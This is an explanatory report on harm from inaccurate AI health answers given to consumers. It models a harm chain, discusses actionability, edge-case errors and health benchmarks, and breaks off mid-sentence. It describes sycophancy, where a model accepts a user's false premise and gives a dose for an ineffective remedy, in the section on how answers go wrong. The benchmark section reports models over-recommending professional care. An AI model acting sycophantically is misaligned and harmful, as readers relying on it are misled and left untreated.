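# Inaccurate AI health information for consumers: how rare errors and well-earned trust can lead to harm

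## AI health answers and how an error becomes an injury

An AI health answer is text that a language model writes in reply to a health question, in a chatbot or above a page of search results. Many readers of these answers are consumers, people without medical training who want health information for themselves or their family outside a clinical visit. Even if most answers are correct, a small share of wrong ones could put people in hospital, because hundreds of millions of people read these answers and have good reason to trust most of them. How often this occurs depends on what happens between the error and the injury.

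### Where consumers meet AI health answers

Health is among the most common subjects people ask about when they use general chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (July 2026) reports that more than 300 million people a week bring health questions to ChatGPT. Its *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (January 2026) gave a figure of 230 million. That earlier count covered "health and wellness" questions, so it presumably includes people who wanted a workout plan as well as people with chest pain. Among Americans who use AI for health, 84% use ChatGPT and 49% use Gemini, according to a January survey in EMARKETER's *OpenAI’s broader ‘Health in ChatGPT’ rollout tests consumer trust in AI*.

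AI summaries in search also reach people who never set out to use AI. Google's AI Overviews are short generated texts that sit above the ordinary links. AI Mode is a conversational version of the search page, which readers can enter by asking a follow-up question under an Overview. Cai (2026), reporting on a Google keynote in May, put monthly users across all subjects at 2.5 billion for AI Overviews and about 1 billion for AI Mode. In March, Google said people ask it a billion health questions a day, according to the trade outlet PPC Land. The questions have also grown three times longer on average, because people now describe their situation instead of typing a keyword.

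It is less clear how many of that billion get an AI-generated answer. Search Engine Roundtable's *Almost Half Of Google Searches Have AI Overviews & Climbing* (2026) cites two trackers that put AI Overviews on 43% to 48% of all Google queries. For healthcare keywords, the share was 89% in December 2025, according to BrightEdge data in EMARKETER's *AI Overviews stumble on some health queries*. A keyword count may give a rare phrase the same weight as a common one, so the share of healthcare searches with an AI Overview could differ from 89%.

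Dedicated health products can also use the user's own data. On 7 January 2026, OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health, a separate space inside ChatGPT where a small group of early users could connect medical records and wellness apps. These users had more than 70% of their health conversations outside that space. So when OpenAI opened the product to US adults on 23 July, as Health in ChatGPT, it let the chatbot draw on connected records in any conversation, with the user's permission. Amazon launched a competing product, Health AI, in the app for its One Medical clinics in January and extended it to its main shopping site in March. Also in March, Google announced that US users testing its Fitbit health coach would soon be able to share their medical records with it.

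In a June Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults, 34% said they ever use chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026, *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*). A quarter of all adults use them to work out what is causing symptoms, 20% to understand lab results, and 15% to help decide whether to go to a doctor. Use is most common among adults under 30 (44%) and least common among those 65 and older (17%), though NORC's *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps* reports the biggest recent increases among people aged 45 and older.

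In June, KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, found that 29% of adults turn to chatbots for health at least monthly, up from 17% in 2024, according to KSYL's *Americans are increasingly using AI bots*. Surveys about chatbots don't count people who read only the AI summary above their search results. KFF (2026) reported in March that 68% of adults had looked for health information through a search engine in the past year, so the share of Americans who read AI health answers is probably well above a third.

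### How a model writes an answer, and how it goes wrong

A language model is a program that developers train on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Given a question, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats until the answer is complete. Before release, developers train the model further, partly on people's ratings of its answers, to make it more likely to follow a question with a helpful reply. Many products also run a web search and feed the results to the model, and newer models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer.

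These steps help, but none guarantees that a finished sentence is true, and a false sentence reads as fluently as a true one. In *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2026) warn that users may mistake polished writing for reliable information and fail to check it when checking matters most.

Some wrong answers contain invented facts, which researchers call hallucinations. For example, a model may give a maximum dose that appears in no reference work, or cite a study that does not exist.

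Some wrong answers were once correct. A model's training data ends at a date called its knowledge cutoff. If a medical body later changes the recommended age for a screening test, a model without web access will still give the previous age, as confidently as it gives settled facts. Searching the web reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. DeVerna and colleagues note that a system can draw on many sources without prioritising the reliable ones. Summarising sources can also reduce careful, conditional guidance to a simple rule.

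An answer can also be right for most people but wrong for the person asking, because the model lacks a fact about them. According to EMARKETER, a Guardian investigation found AI Overviews that gave normal ranges for liver tests without accounting for age or sex. A doctor would have the patient's chart or would ask. A chatbot has what the user typed and any records the user has connected, and OpenAI warns that those records may still list a medication the person has stopped taking. Mistakes of this kind are often errors of omission, in which the answer leaves out a warning or fact the reader needed. In an error of commission, the answer says something false, such as an invented dose, or recommends something harmful.

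A model can also cause harm by agreeing with a user's mistake. Suppose someone asks how much of a herbal supplement to take to clear up a kidney infection. The model should reply that the supplement will not clear the infection, which needs prompt medical treatment. If it accepts the user's assumption and gives a dose, the infection still goes untreated, even if the dose is safe. Researchers call this tendency sycophancy. A common explanation is that people tend to rate agreement highly, so training on their ratings makes agreement more likely.

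Answer quality also varies by product and by how the question is worded, so two people with the same problem can get different advice.

### Nobody qualified reads the answer first

Language models used in hospitals and clinics can fail in the same ways, but a clinician who asks one for a dose knows roughly what the right number is and can catch a wrong one. Clinical use is also subject to licensing, malpractice liability, medical-device regulation and institutional review. DeVerna and colleagues call this oversight imperfect but observe that consumer chatbots fall entirely outside it.

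Users of a consumer AI product may act on a health answer before a doctor has checked it. An Associated Press story that PBS (2026) carried in April describes a 42-year-old woman in Texas who takes weight-loss injections and asks ChatGPT about symptoms instead of calling her doctor. A user can still choose to consult a doctor later, but a wrongly reassuring answer makes that less likely.

AI companies tell users to involve a healthcare provider. In January, OpenAI described ChatGPT Health as "not intended for diagnosis or treatment", and in July it encouraged people to verify important information and discuss medical decisions with their provider. But a quarter of US adults use chatbots to work out what is causing their symptoms, which is very close to diagnosis, and advice to verify leaves the checking to the user.

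### The harm chain

For a wrong answer to injure someone, the reader has to miss the error and act on it, and the action has to do damage. A man who replaced his table salt with sodium bromide after consulting ChatGPT, and went to hospital with bromide poisoning, is the example with which DeVerna and colleagues open their paper. This sequence is the harm chain, and a product of five factors describes it:

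**H = N × e × m × a × s**

H is the total damage over some period, in whatever unit s uses. The values in the table are invented, to show the arithmetic.

| Factor | Meaning | Invented value | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| N | AI health answers that consumers read in the period | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 answers |
| e | Share of answers with a harmful error | 1% | 10,000 harmful errors |
| m | Share of those errors that the reader misses | 60% | 6,000 missed errors |
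| a | Share of missed errors that the reader acts on | 10% | 600 harmful actions |
| s | Average damage per harmful action | Half a day in hospital | 300 days in hospital |

Each share applies only to what the previous row leaves over, so the value of m has to come from harmful errors. If readers catch most silly mistakes but miss most wrong doses, a catch rate for all errors would make the product look safer than it is. Acting on an answer includes doing nothing, as when someone stays at home because the answer described their symptoms as harmless. A gatekeeper (a person or rule that can block an action, such as a prescriber or pharmacist) lowers a. Because s is an average, half a day in hospital could mean 600 people with trivial injuries or a handful with terrible ones.

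Nobody outside the companies knows N. OpenAI publishes the number of people per week and Google publishes the number of questions per day, but neither publishes a count of answers. If 300 million people a week each get at least one health answer from ChatGPT, that product alone gives at least 15.6 billion a year. The harm that results also depends on e, m and a, which are the terms in dispute. With 15.6 billion answers, there would be about 15,600 harmful actions a year if one answer in a million led to one, and about 16 if one in a billion did.

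H is also a gross figure. It leaves out the injuries that correct answers prevent, as well as what people would have done, and what would have happened, without the AI answer. A product with a large H can still do more good than harm.

### The argument in premises

With the factors in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. Consumers read a very large number of AI health answers, and no qualified person checks those answers first (N).
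2. A small share of the answers contain an error that could do damage. The serious errors gather in edge cases, meaning people or situations for which the usually correct answer is wrong, such as a newborn or someone with kidney disease (e).
3. Readers miss many of these errors, because to someone without medical training a wrong answer looks like a right one (m).
4. Readers act on some of the errors they miss, since much health advice can be followed without passing a gatekeeper (a).
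5. Some of those actions do serious damage (s).
6. As e falls, m rises. People who have had many good answers come to trust the system and check it less than its error rate and the stakes warrant, which is complacency.

AI health answers can injure people even when most of the answers are right, and lowering the error rate reduces injuries by less than one would expect from the drop in errors alone.

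Because the factors multiply, a critic could rebut the claim that people get hurt by showing that any one factor is close to zero, for example that people almost never act on a chatbot's advice without asking someone else. Premise 6 is needed for the claim about improvement, but not for the claim that people get hurt.

The invented numbers illustrate how large the effect in premise 6 could be. If e halves to 0.5% and nothing else changes, the 300 days in hospital become 150. If m also rises from 60% to 90%, the total is 225 days, so complacency cancels half of the gain. It could not cancel all of it, because the total would be only 250 days even if readers missed every error. With m at 90%, the total would return to 300 days if people also asked a third more questions, which is possible if better answers attract more use. In the strongest version of the premise, a more accurate system does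 more damage per answer, which requires m to grow by a larger factor than e shrinks. When e halves, m must more than double, which is possible only if readers were catching more than half of the harmful errors to begin with.

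## Actionability: which errors a reader can act on alone

Actionability is how easily a reader can act on a text, including by deciding not to do something. It strongly affects *a*, the share of missed errors that readers act on, and can differ greatly between errors that look equally serious.

### How health educators measure actionability

Health educators want their material to be actionable. A leaflet that explains asthma well but not how to use an inhaler is not much help during an attack. In 2010 the US Department of Health and Human Services made it a national goal to provide health information that is accurate, accessible and actionable. The department's Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) publishes the Patient Education Materials Assessment Tool (PEMAT), a checklist for judging leaflets and videos. According to AHRQ's *What Is the PEMAT?*, material is actionable when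 people of varying backgrounds and reading skills "can identify what they can do based on the information presented".

For printed material, AHRQ has the rater agree or disagree with seven statements about actionability. In short, the material:

- identifies at least one action the user can take
- addresses the user directly when it describes actions
- breaks any action into explicit, manageable steps
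- provides a tool, such as a checklist, wherever one could help
- gives simple instructions or examples for any calculation
- explains how to use any charts or tables to take action
- uses pictures wherever they could make the instructions easier to follow

Each "agree" earns one point, and the score is the percentage of possible points earned. Items about calculations and charts don't count if the material has none. If a chatbot's answer names a dose, addresses the reader as "you" and sets out the steps, but has no checklist, picture, chart or calculation, it earns three of five possible points, or 60%.

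The tool's developers tested 12 leaflets and videos on 47 US adults. People correctly answered 76% of the questions about what to do after material that scored at least 70% for actionability, compared with 63% after material that scored lower. The test was small, but it suggests that people have a better idea of what to do after actionable material.

If the material is wrong, the same gain means more people know exactly how to do the wrong thing. AHRQ points out that PEMAT does not assess accuracy, so a dangerous dose in clear numbered steps can score as well as the correct dose.

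Actionability also differs from clarity, which PEMAT scores separately as "understandability". An explanation of how the liver breaks down a drug can be clear without giving the reader anything to do. Actionability differs from persuasiveness too, since a moving story about lung cancer may convince a smoker to quit without explaining how, and dosing instructions can be easy to follow even if they don't convince anyone. Chatbots are good at writing answers that are clear, persuasive and actionable, and wrong answers with all three qualities are the most dangerous.

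### Three false statements about one painkiller

Acetaminophen, also known as paracetamol, is a painkiller that hospitals can give through a drip and shops sell as tablets. The usual maximum for a healthy adult is 4 grams in 24 hours by either route, and an overdose can destroy the liver. Consider three false statements that an AI health answer might contain:

1. Acetaminophen relieves pain by acting on the same receptors as morphine.
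2. A hospital can safely give an adult 8 grams of acetaminophen a day through a drip.
3. An adult can safely take 8 grams of acetaminophen a day in tablets.

The claim about receptors gives the reader nothing to do. Someone might infer that the drug is addictive and avoid it, but they would have to make that inference themselves.

The wrong drip dose is dangerous but unlikely to reach a patient this way. A doctor has to prescribe the infusion and a nurse has to set it up, often after a pharmacist has checked the order. If a patient reads the wrong number and asks for more, the staff will refuse.

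The tablet dose involves the same drug and the same wrong number, but the reader can take it without going through anyone else. They may already have sixteen 500 mg tablets in the bathroom cabinet and could start taking them tonight.

PEMAT would not distinguish the drip dose from the tablet dose, because AHRQ tells raters to judge only what is in the material, and whether a nurse controls access to the drug depends on the reader's circumstances. Judging how dangerous an error is requires asking both whether the text tells the reader what to do and whether the reader can do it without anyone else's agreement.

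Prescription rules offer less protection than they seem to, because they control who gets a drug but not how that person takes it at home. In a March 2026 poll by KFF (2026), 66% of US adults were taking a prescription medicine, and 31% were taking four or more. These people already have their medicines, so if a chatbot wrongly tells one of them to stop a drug or double the dose, they can do so without asking anyone.

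Many people already change their treatment for other reasons. Because of cost, 19% of adults in the same poll had cut pills in half or skipped doses in the past year, and 31% had taken an over-the-counter drug instead of filling a prescription, up from 21% in 2023. The poll did not measure whether AI played any part in these choices. But someone choosing an over-the-counter substitute has good reason to ask a chatbot which one to buy, and no prescriber will see the answer.

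### When the action is to stay at home

Some of the most actionable errors contain no instruction. Suppose a man with pressure in his chest asks whether it could be heartburn, reads that heartburn is the likely cause, and so stays at home. If he is having a heart attack, the answer is false reassurance, a form of under-triage (advising less urgent care than the person needs).

Staying at home takes no money, skill or equipment, and it is probably what he wanted to do. A pharmacist can refuse to sell a drug, but no professional can stop someone from staying at home, though his wife might object if he tells her. PEMAT could miss the problem completely because AHRQ defines an action as "a recommended behavior or instruction", and a sentence such as "this is usually harmless" is neither.

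Over-triage, which means advising more urgent care than the person needs, sends the reader to clinicians who can correct the mistake. Someone who goes to an emergency department with heartburn, for example, will see a nurse and then a doctor. False reassurance lacks this safeguard because it keeps the reader away from clinicians. An unnecessary visit still takes time and money, and crowded emergency departments delay care for other people.

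False reassurance probably does little damage most of the time, because most minor symptoms clear up and many conditions can wait a week. But a stroke needs immediate treatment, so the damage depends almost entirely on which illness the answer missed. DeVerna and colleagues point out that a wrongly reassured user may not link a late diagnosis to the conversation that delayed it.

### Answers that give two levels of urgency

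Some answers leave the reader to work out which action to take. For example, Hua, Na and Ayubcha (*CARE-BENCH*, 2026) asked ChatGPT in May what to do about feeling dizzy. The answer began with advice to sit or lie down, sip water and perhaps eat something light. The next paragraph advised calling 911 if the dizziness was "new/severe" or came with any of more than a dozen other signs. Its questions came only at the end: whether the room was spinning, whether the user had eaten, and whether they could walk steadily.

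Each part of the answer is medically reasonable. But people who ask a chatbot about dizziness have often just become dizzy, so "new" could apply to a large share of them. A reader who had skipped lunch might call an ambulance, and one having a stroke might drink a glass of water instead. Hua and colleagues argue that the chatbot should have asked for the missing facts and given brief safety precautions, and that a dizzy person would struggle to find these at the bottom of a long answer.

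Their benchmark tests whether models choose the right next step as a patient reveals more information. They built its 500 cases from medical dialogues and online consultations, using GPT-5.5 and human review. Each case has up to three stages. At each stage, the right response is to ask for information, advise self-care or monitoring, recommend a non-urgent appointment, or recommend urgent care. Eleven models answered 269 test stages twice, once with only the patient's words and once with a short added instruction to be brief, be safe, and give the appropriate next action.

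| Right next step | Models chose it, patient's words only | Models chose it, with added instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for information | 19.0% | 33.5% |
| Self-care or monitoring | 54.7% | 45.3% |
| Non-urgent appointment | 47.8% | 73.4% |
| Urgent care | 72.9% | 75.8% |

Without the instruction, the models failed to recommend urgent care in about 27% of the stages that called for it. The instruction barely changed that rate, but it made the models much more likely to recommend an appointment, including for people who could have looked after themselves.

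The models did worst when they should have asked a question first. Even with the instruction, they failed to ask two times out of three, most often recommending a non-urgent appointment instead. Sometimes the reader needs an answer that only asks a question, even though it is less actionable. Hua and colleagues give the example of a user who follows advice to monitor a symptom before mentioning how long it has lasted or what other illnesses they have.

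The results also varied widely between models. With the instruction, GPT-5.5 missed 10% of urgent stages, while HuatuoGPT-o1, a small open medical model, missed 57%. GPT-5.5's rate was low partly because it often recommended professional care, including in 57% of the stages that did not yet call for it.

The scoring is lenient on answers that give conflicting advice about urgency. GPT-5.5 classified each response, and the rule was to record the most urgent level when a response gave conflicting ones for the same situation. An answer that recommended both resting at home and going to hospital would therefore count as urgent care, although a reader could follow the advice to rest. On the other hand, a 300-token limit (roughly 225 words) cut some answers short, which Hua and colleagues estimate could have affected up to 9% of the results. The cases are also tidier than real conversations, and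 no patient acted on the answers.

### The 2018 voice-assistant experiment

An older experiment did include the reader. In *Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants for Medical Information*, Bickmore, Trinh and colleagues (2018) had 54 adults ask Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant about medical problems. In one scenario, the participant has a headache, a nut allergy and asthma, takes a blood thinner, and wants to know which painkiller to use.

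Each participant was to try two medication problems and one emergency with each assistant. They read each scenario, handed it back, and questioned the assistant in their own words for up to five minutes. A researcher then asked what they would do next. A doctor and a pharmacist rated the worst harm that each intended action could cause, on a scale from no harm to death.

Participants named an action in 168 of 394 tasks. Of those 168 intended actions, 49 (29%) could have caused some harm, and 27 (16%) could have caused death. As shares of all 394 tasks, the figures are 12.4% and 6.9%. *Mitigating Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants for Medical Information*, a later paper on the same problem, reports the 29% and 16% as shares of "queries", which more than doubles the apparent risk per question.

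| Assistant | Tasks | Participant named an action | Could have caused harm | Could have caused death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexa | 136 | 11 | 2 | 2 |
| Google Assistant | 129 | 57 | 20 | 7 |
| Siri | 129 | 100 | 27 | 18 |

Alexa had the fewest dangerous outcomes because it hardly ever gave people anything to act on. Siri, which usually displayed a list of web pages, led to an intended action in more than three quarters of tasks. It was less likely than Google Assistant to cause harm per action (27% against 35%) but more likely to per question (21% against 16%), because more of its answers led to an intended action. Participants also liked Siri best and thought they were most likely to follow its recommendations.

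One participant had to find out how many drinks they could have while taking OxyContin, an opioid painkiller that can kill when combined with alcohol. Siri responded by setting an alarm for 10 p.m., and the participant concluded that it was safe to drink until then.

Other mistakes could happen even with a much better system. Bickmore and colleagues analysed 44 of the harmful cases and attributed 13 to the assistant alone, 20 to the user alone, and 11 to both. In the most common pattern, the user left out a detail such as a drug they were taking, the assistant correctly answered the incomplete question, and the user accepted the answer.

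These percentages should not be applied to current chatbots, because the 2018 assistants often misheard people and could barely follow a conversation. Bickmore and colleagues also wrote problems they knew the assistants could not handle, and rated the worst harm that could follow rather than the likely harm. The laboratory experiment measured what participants intended to do after a bad answer about a condition they did not have, and none of them took any medication.

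### Do people act on the answers?

A critic could accept all this and still argue that *a* is close to zero, because people ask chatbots about health out of curiosity or to prepare for an appointment, and leave the decisions to their doctor.

That description is accurate for many users. In the March KFF poll, 58% of people who had used AI for physical health advice in the past year followed up with a doctor or other provider afterward. Some of the questions did not involve a decision. The most common use was looking up symptoms or general information about a condition.

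About 12% of all US adults took a physical health question to AI and did not follow up with a professional. Among adults under 30, the share was 21%. Follow-up was less common for mental health questions, where only 42% of users later saw a professional.

The reasons people gave also suggest that many of them had a decision to make:

| Major reason for using AI for health | Share of users |
|---|---|
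| Wanted quick information or support | 65% |
| Wanted to look things up before deciding whether to see a provider | 41% |
| Felt more comfortable looking things up privately | 36% |
| Could not afford to see a provider | 19% |
| Had no regular provider or could not get an appointment | 18% |

People who can't afford a doctor are less likely to have one check an AI's answer. 16% of all adults have used AI to help decide whether to seek care for a physical problem.

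The follow-up figures are only a rough guide to safety. Someone may have taken the wrong dose on Monday and seen a doctor on Thursday, and KFF would count them among the 58% who followed up. Most of those who didn't may have had no need to.

A survey by Gallup and the non-profit West Health asked more directly about changed behaviour. Raynes and Maese report in *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits* that 14% of people who had used AI for health in the past 30 days had skipped a visit in that time because of what the AI told them. The question, given in West Health-Gallup's *Avoided healthcare visit due to AI-generated healthcare information (last 30 days)*, was about a provider "you otherwise would have seen", so it excludes people who would have stayed at home anyway. About 2,400 people answered it in late 2025.

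Raynes and Maese estimate that the 14% represents 14 million adults. That implies about 100 million recent users, but only 25% of adults in the same survey, or roughly 67 million people, had used an AI tool or chatbot for health information at all. The percentage is probably more reliable than the total. Many of the skipped visits may also have been unnecessary, in which case the AI saved people time and money.

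Even so, *a* is probably not close to zero, because one recent user in seven reports skipping a visit within a month. The man who replaced his table salt with sodium bromide also shows that some people will follow unusual advice long enough to end up in hospital.

Bickmore and colleagues recorded intentions in an imagined situation, while the KFF and Gallup surveys recorded what people remembered doing. Intentions can be a poor guide to behaviour, as Ayre, Taba and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically about asking ChatGPT health questions?* They showed Australian adults without a university education a short animation or a set of images about the risks of using ChatGPT for health. People who saw the animation rated their intention to ask riskier questions, such as whether to see a doctor about a symptom, at 2.42 on a five-point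 scale, compared with 3.12 in a control group. It is unknown whether these people went on to ask fewer such questions.

People may also misremember, forgetting advice that turned out fine or crediting a chatbot with a decision they had already made. The best evidence would come from observed behaviour, such as chat records matched to pharmacy purchases and clinic visits. But the AI companies hold the chat records and, according to DeVerna and colleagues, give researchers no way to collect them.

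Even perfect survey data would not give a value for *a*, because the surveys cover people who acted on any answer, right or wrong. Readers might act on wrong answers less often if the errors tend to sound odd, or more often if the wrong answer is the one they were hoping for.

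## Rare errors and edge cases: why average accuracy hides risk

The share of answers with a harmful error (*e* in the harm chain) is an average across everyone who asks, so two chatbots with the same average can put very different people at risk.

### Random errors and systematic errors

A random error can affect any user. The software picks each word partly by chance, so the same question can get a good answer one time and a bad one the next. If 1% of answers go wrong this way, every user has a 1% chance of a bad answer each time they ask.

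A systematic error happens to the same kind of person nearly every time. If a chatbot gives everyone an answer that is right for 99% of people, its average accuracy is 99%, but the other 1% get a wrong answer whenever they ask.

Someone who asks three times and goes with the majority answer will be wrong only about 3 times in 10,000 if errors are purely random. But a systematic error will give them the same wrong answer all three times, which they may take as confirmation.

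Asking a different chatbot can help. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions*, Draelos, Afreen and colleagues (2025) found that four chatbots mostly failed on different questions. But all four struggled with a question about bleeding in pregnancy, where the right advice depends on how far along the pregnancy is. Switching chatbots is unlikely to help if none of them has the information needed to answer.

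A systematic error can be easier for developers to fix than a random one, because one correction may protect everyone in the affected group. It can also be harder to find, because a test will reveal it only if the test includes someone from that group. If one user in 1,000 has the relevant condition, a random sample of 500 users has about a 61% chance of including no one who has it.

### Potassium and high blood pressure

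Draelos and colleagues also asked how to lower blood pressure quickly. Gemini's suggestions included eating more potassium-rich foods, such as fruit, vegetables and legumes. This is sound advice for most people with high blood pressure, because potassium helps the body get rid of sodium. But the kidneys have to clear the extra potassium. In people who have advanced kidney disease or take certain medicines, potassium can build up in the blood (hyperkalaemia) and disturb the heart's rhythm or stop the heart.

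Suppose 10,000 people ask this question and 100 of them need to limit their potassium. A chatbot that gives everyone the advice that suits the other 9,900 is 99% accurate, but it is wrong for all 100 who need different advice.

People who ask this question are probably more likely to be at risk than the general population. High blood pressure damages the kidneys, and kidney disease raises blood pressure. Some common blood pressure drugs also raise potassium, and *Rethinking Potassium Management in Chronic Kidney Disease* lists them among the reasons to monitor a patient closely.

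The advice would not injure everyone in this group. The best evidence comes from research on salt substitutes, in which potassium chloride replaces some of the sodium chloride. *Lifestyle Changes for the Treatment of Hypertension* describes a trial of 20,995 high-risk adults in rural China in which a salt substitute reduced strokes by 14% and deaths by 12% over nearly five years. Serious problems attributed to high potassium were not significantly more common among people using the substitute, although the researchers did not routinely measure blood potassium.

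According to an Australian position statement, *Potassium-enriched salt for patients with hypertension*, no trial has shown clinical harm from high potassium caused by these salts. But almost all the trials excluded people at risk of high potassium, so they provide little evidence about the people for whom advice to use these salts might be dangerous.

*Hyperkalemia Caused by Potassium-Enriched Salt in a Hospitalized Patient*, a case report, cites a model in which replacing ordinary salt with potassium-enriched salt would prevent 461,000 deaths from cardiovascular disease but cause 11,000 from hyperkalaemia in people with chronic kidney disease. The switch would prevent about 42 deaths for each one it caused, so its average effect would look excellent despite thousands of deaths in one identifiable group.

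Even within that group, the advice may do more good than harm. *Stakeholder perspectives on scaling up potassium-enriched salt to reduce cardiovascular disease* cites analyses for the UK and China that project benefits even among people at higher risk of hyperkalaemia. Advanced kidney disease is the clearest concern, but *Rethinking Potassium Management in Chronic Kidney Disease* recommends an individual diet plan with close monitoring rather than the same restriction for everyone.

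Under the Australian statement, a health professional is expected to ask about these risks and check the patient's kidneys before recommending the salt. The main concern in the statement is that people who shouldn't use the salt will start using it on their own. Someone who gets the idea from a chatbot may do this.

### An invented estimate of serious injuries

The harm chain can estimate serious injuries instead of days in hospital, using new invented numbers. Here, *s* is the share of harmful actions that cause serious injury.

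| Step | Invented value | What remains each day |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that consumers read (N) | 10 million | 10,000,000 answers |
| Share with a harmful error (e) | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 harmful errors |
| Share of those errors that readers miss (m) | 80% | 8,000 missed errors |
| Share of missed errors that readers act on (a) | 10% | 800 harmful actions |
| Share of those actions that cause serious injury (s) | 5% | 40 serious injuries |

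Suppose AI systems give consumers 10 million health answers a day, and 99.9% of those answers contain no harmful error. If the chance that any one answer leads to a serious injury is 1 in 250,000, there would still be 14,600 serious injuries a year.

The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the others as they were. These values are also invented.

| Input | Lower value | Injuries a day | Higher value | Injuries a day |
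|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers a day | 1 million | 4 | 140 million | 560 |
| Harmful errors | 1 in 10,000 | 4 | 1 in 100 | 400 |
| Missed | 40% | 20 | 100% | 50 |
| Acted on | 1% | 4 | 30% | 120 |
| Serious injury | 0.1% | 0.8 | 10% | 80 |

The higher number of answers may be realistic. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) refers to "billions of messages a week" about health. If that means at least two billion, and half of them are ChatGPT's replies, ChatGPT alone writes more than 140 million health answers a day. With the other inputs unchanged, those answers would cause more than 200,000 serious injuries a year. That seems too many to go unnoticed, so the other inputs probably overstate the risk of typical health messages, which include questions about insurance and healthy habits.

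The least certain inputs are *a* and *s*. Researchers have measured error rates many times, though often on questions they chose because mistakes would be dangerous. Surveys about *a* don't separate wrong answers from right ones. To measure *s*, researchers would have to follow people who acted on wrong answers and record how many came to harm. The uncertainty in *m* matters less because *m* can't exceed 100%, so a higher value could add at most 10 injuries a day to the original 40.

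With 10 million answers a day, the estimate ranges from about three serious injuries every two years, using the lower values for the other four inputs, to 3,000 a day, using the higher values. The original figure of 40 therefore illustrates the arithmetic and is not a forecast.

The calculation also uses one average for all harmful errors, which hides the edge cases. Suppose that 9,000 of the 10,000 daily errors affect ordinary cases, where 1% of harmful actions cause serious injury. The other 1,000 affect edge cases, where 41% do. The average is still 5% and the total is still 40 injuries a day, but about 33 of them come from edge cases.

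| What developers fix | Harmful errors a day | Serious injuries a day |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10,000 | 40 |
| 5,000 errors in ordinary cases | 5,000 | 36 |
| 500 errors in edge cases | 9,500 | 24 |

Fixing 5,000 ordinary errors halves the error rate but prevents only 10% of the injuries, compared with about 40% from fixing 500 edge-case errors, which barely changes the error rate.

This makes reports of falling error rates hard to interpret. OpenAI says the share of ChatGPT's health responses with at least one flagged factuality issue fell by 71% in two months. If every kind of harmful error also fell by 71%, the 40 injuries would become about 12. But a check for false statements could miss the advice to eat more potassium-rich food, because nothing in it is false.

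### Do 5% unsafe answers mean 2 million a month?

Draelos and colleagues say in their introduction that 43 million Americans ask a chatbot a medical question at least once a month. They multiply that number by 5%, the unsafe rate of the safest chatbot they tested, and get more than 2 million unsafe answers a month. This counts only one question per person, though a parent with a sick child might ask ten in one evening. If the average user asks five questions a month, the same calculation gives nearly 11 million unsafe answers.

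The 5% rate may overestimate how often chatbots give unsafe answers in everyday use. Draelos and colleagues tested only questions that sought advice about diagnosis or treatment, because these had the most potential for harm. The chatbots also date from late 2024. But many people used chatbots that gave unsafe answers more often.

The physicians marked an answer as unsafe if any part of it could harm a patient who acted on it, so even an exact count of unsafe answers would not measure injuries. With the invented rates above, 2.15 million unsafe answers would cause 8,600 serious injuries, or one for every 250.

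The true figure could be much lower, because an answer that is unsafe for one reader may be safe for another. If physicians mark the potassium advice as unsafe because of the risk to people with kidney disease, every copy of the answer counts as unsafe, including those read by people with healthy kidneys.

### Severity weighting and HealthBench

A test can reflect danger by giving serious mistakes more weight. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs*, tested six models on 2,069 clinical questions, with weights from 1 to 5 according to severity. The models averaged 57.2% overall, and performance dropped by 13.3% in high-risk scenarios. The top scorer, MedGPT, is a product of Medlinker, which employs several of the researchers.

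A dangerous model can still get a high score when questions are weighted by severity. Suppose a model gets 99 minor questions right, each with a weight of 1, and one question about a life-threatening problem wrong, with a weight of 5. Its ordinary score is 99%, and its weighted score is 99 out of 104, or 95%.

Reporting serious errors separately reveals risks that an average score can hide. In *NPCBench* (2026), a test about cancer of the upper throat, GPT-5.1 had the highest average consultation score, 58.4 out of 100, but made a major error in 14.6% of its responses.

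HealthBench, a widely used test of health conversations, combines an answer's good and bad features into one score. According to Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a guide to running the test, OpenAI developed it with 262 physicians from 60 countries. It has 5,000 conversations and more than 48,000 scoring criteria. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a similar Chinese-language test based on clinical practice in China, notes that AI models generated most of HealthBench's conversations.

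Each HealthBench criterion adds points for something a good answer should include, or subtracts points for something it should avoid. Another model checks the answer against each criterion. The score is the total points earned divided by the maximum possible.

Inspect Evals gives the example of a woman with type 2 diabetes who is about to start insulin and fears needles and low blood sugar. A perfect answer earns 22 points, including 7 for safety monitoring and 6 for addressing her fear of needles. An answer that invents clinical information loses 8 points.

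An otherwise perfect answer would score 73% if it ignored her fear of needles and 68% if it left out safety monitoring. The scores are close, but only the second omission could leave her unable to recognise dangerously low blood sugar. An answer that met every positive criterion but invented a clinical fact would score 64%.

Draelos and colleagues also object that HealthBench penalises unsafe advice only if a physician listed that particular mistake in advance. There are far more ways to give bad advice than anyone could list.

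OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives these scores, adjusted for the length of the answers:

| Version of the test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 56.5 | 57.0 | 58.3 |
| HealthBench Hard (1,000 difficult conversations) | 31.5 | 33.1 | 36.6 |
| HealthBench Consensus (behaviours that physicians agree are important) | 95.6 | 95.5 | 95.5 |
| HealthBench Professional (questions from clinicians) | 51.8 | 60.5 | 64.7 |

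A safe answer can lose points for leaving out useful detail, so a score of 58.3 does not mean that 41.7% of the answers were wrong. OpenAI believes the main HealthBench test is approaching a noise ceiling, where it can no longer reliably distinguish better models. The Consensus score has hardly changed across these three models. The missing points could come from mistakes that newer models still make or from errors in the grading.

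### The worst of several answers

Testers can also use HealthBench to find out how bad a model's worst answers are. They ask each question *k* times, keep only the lowest score for each question, and average those lowest scores. For *n* questions:

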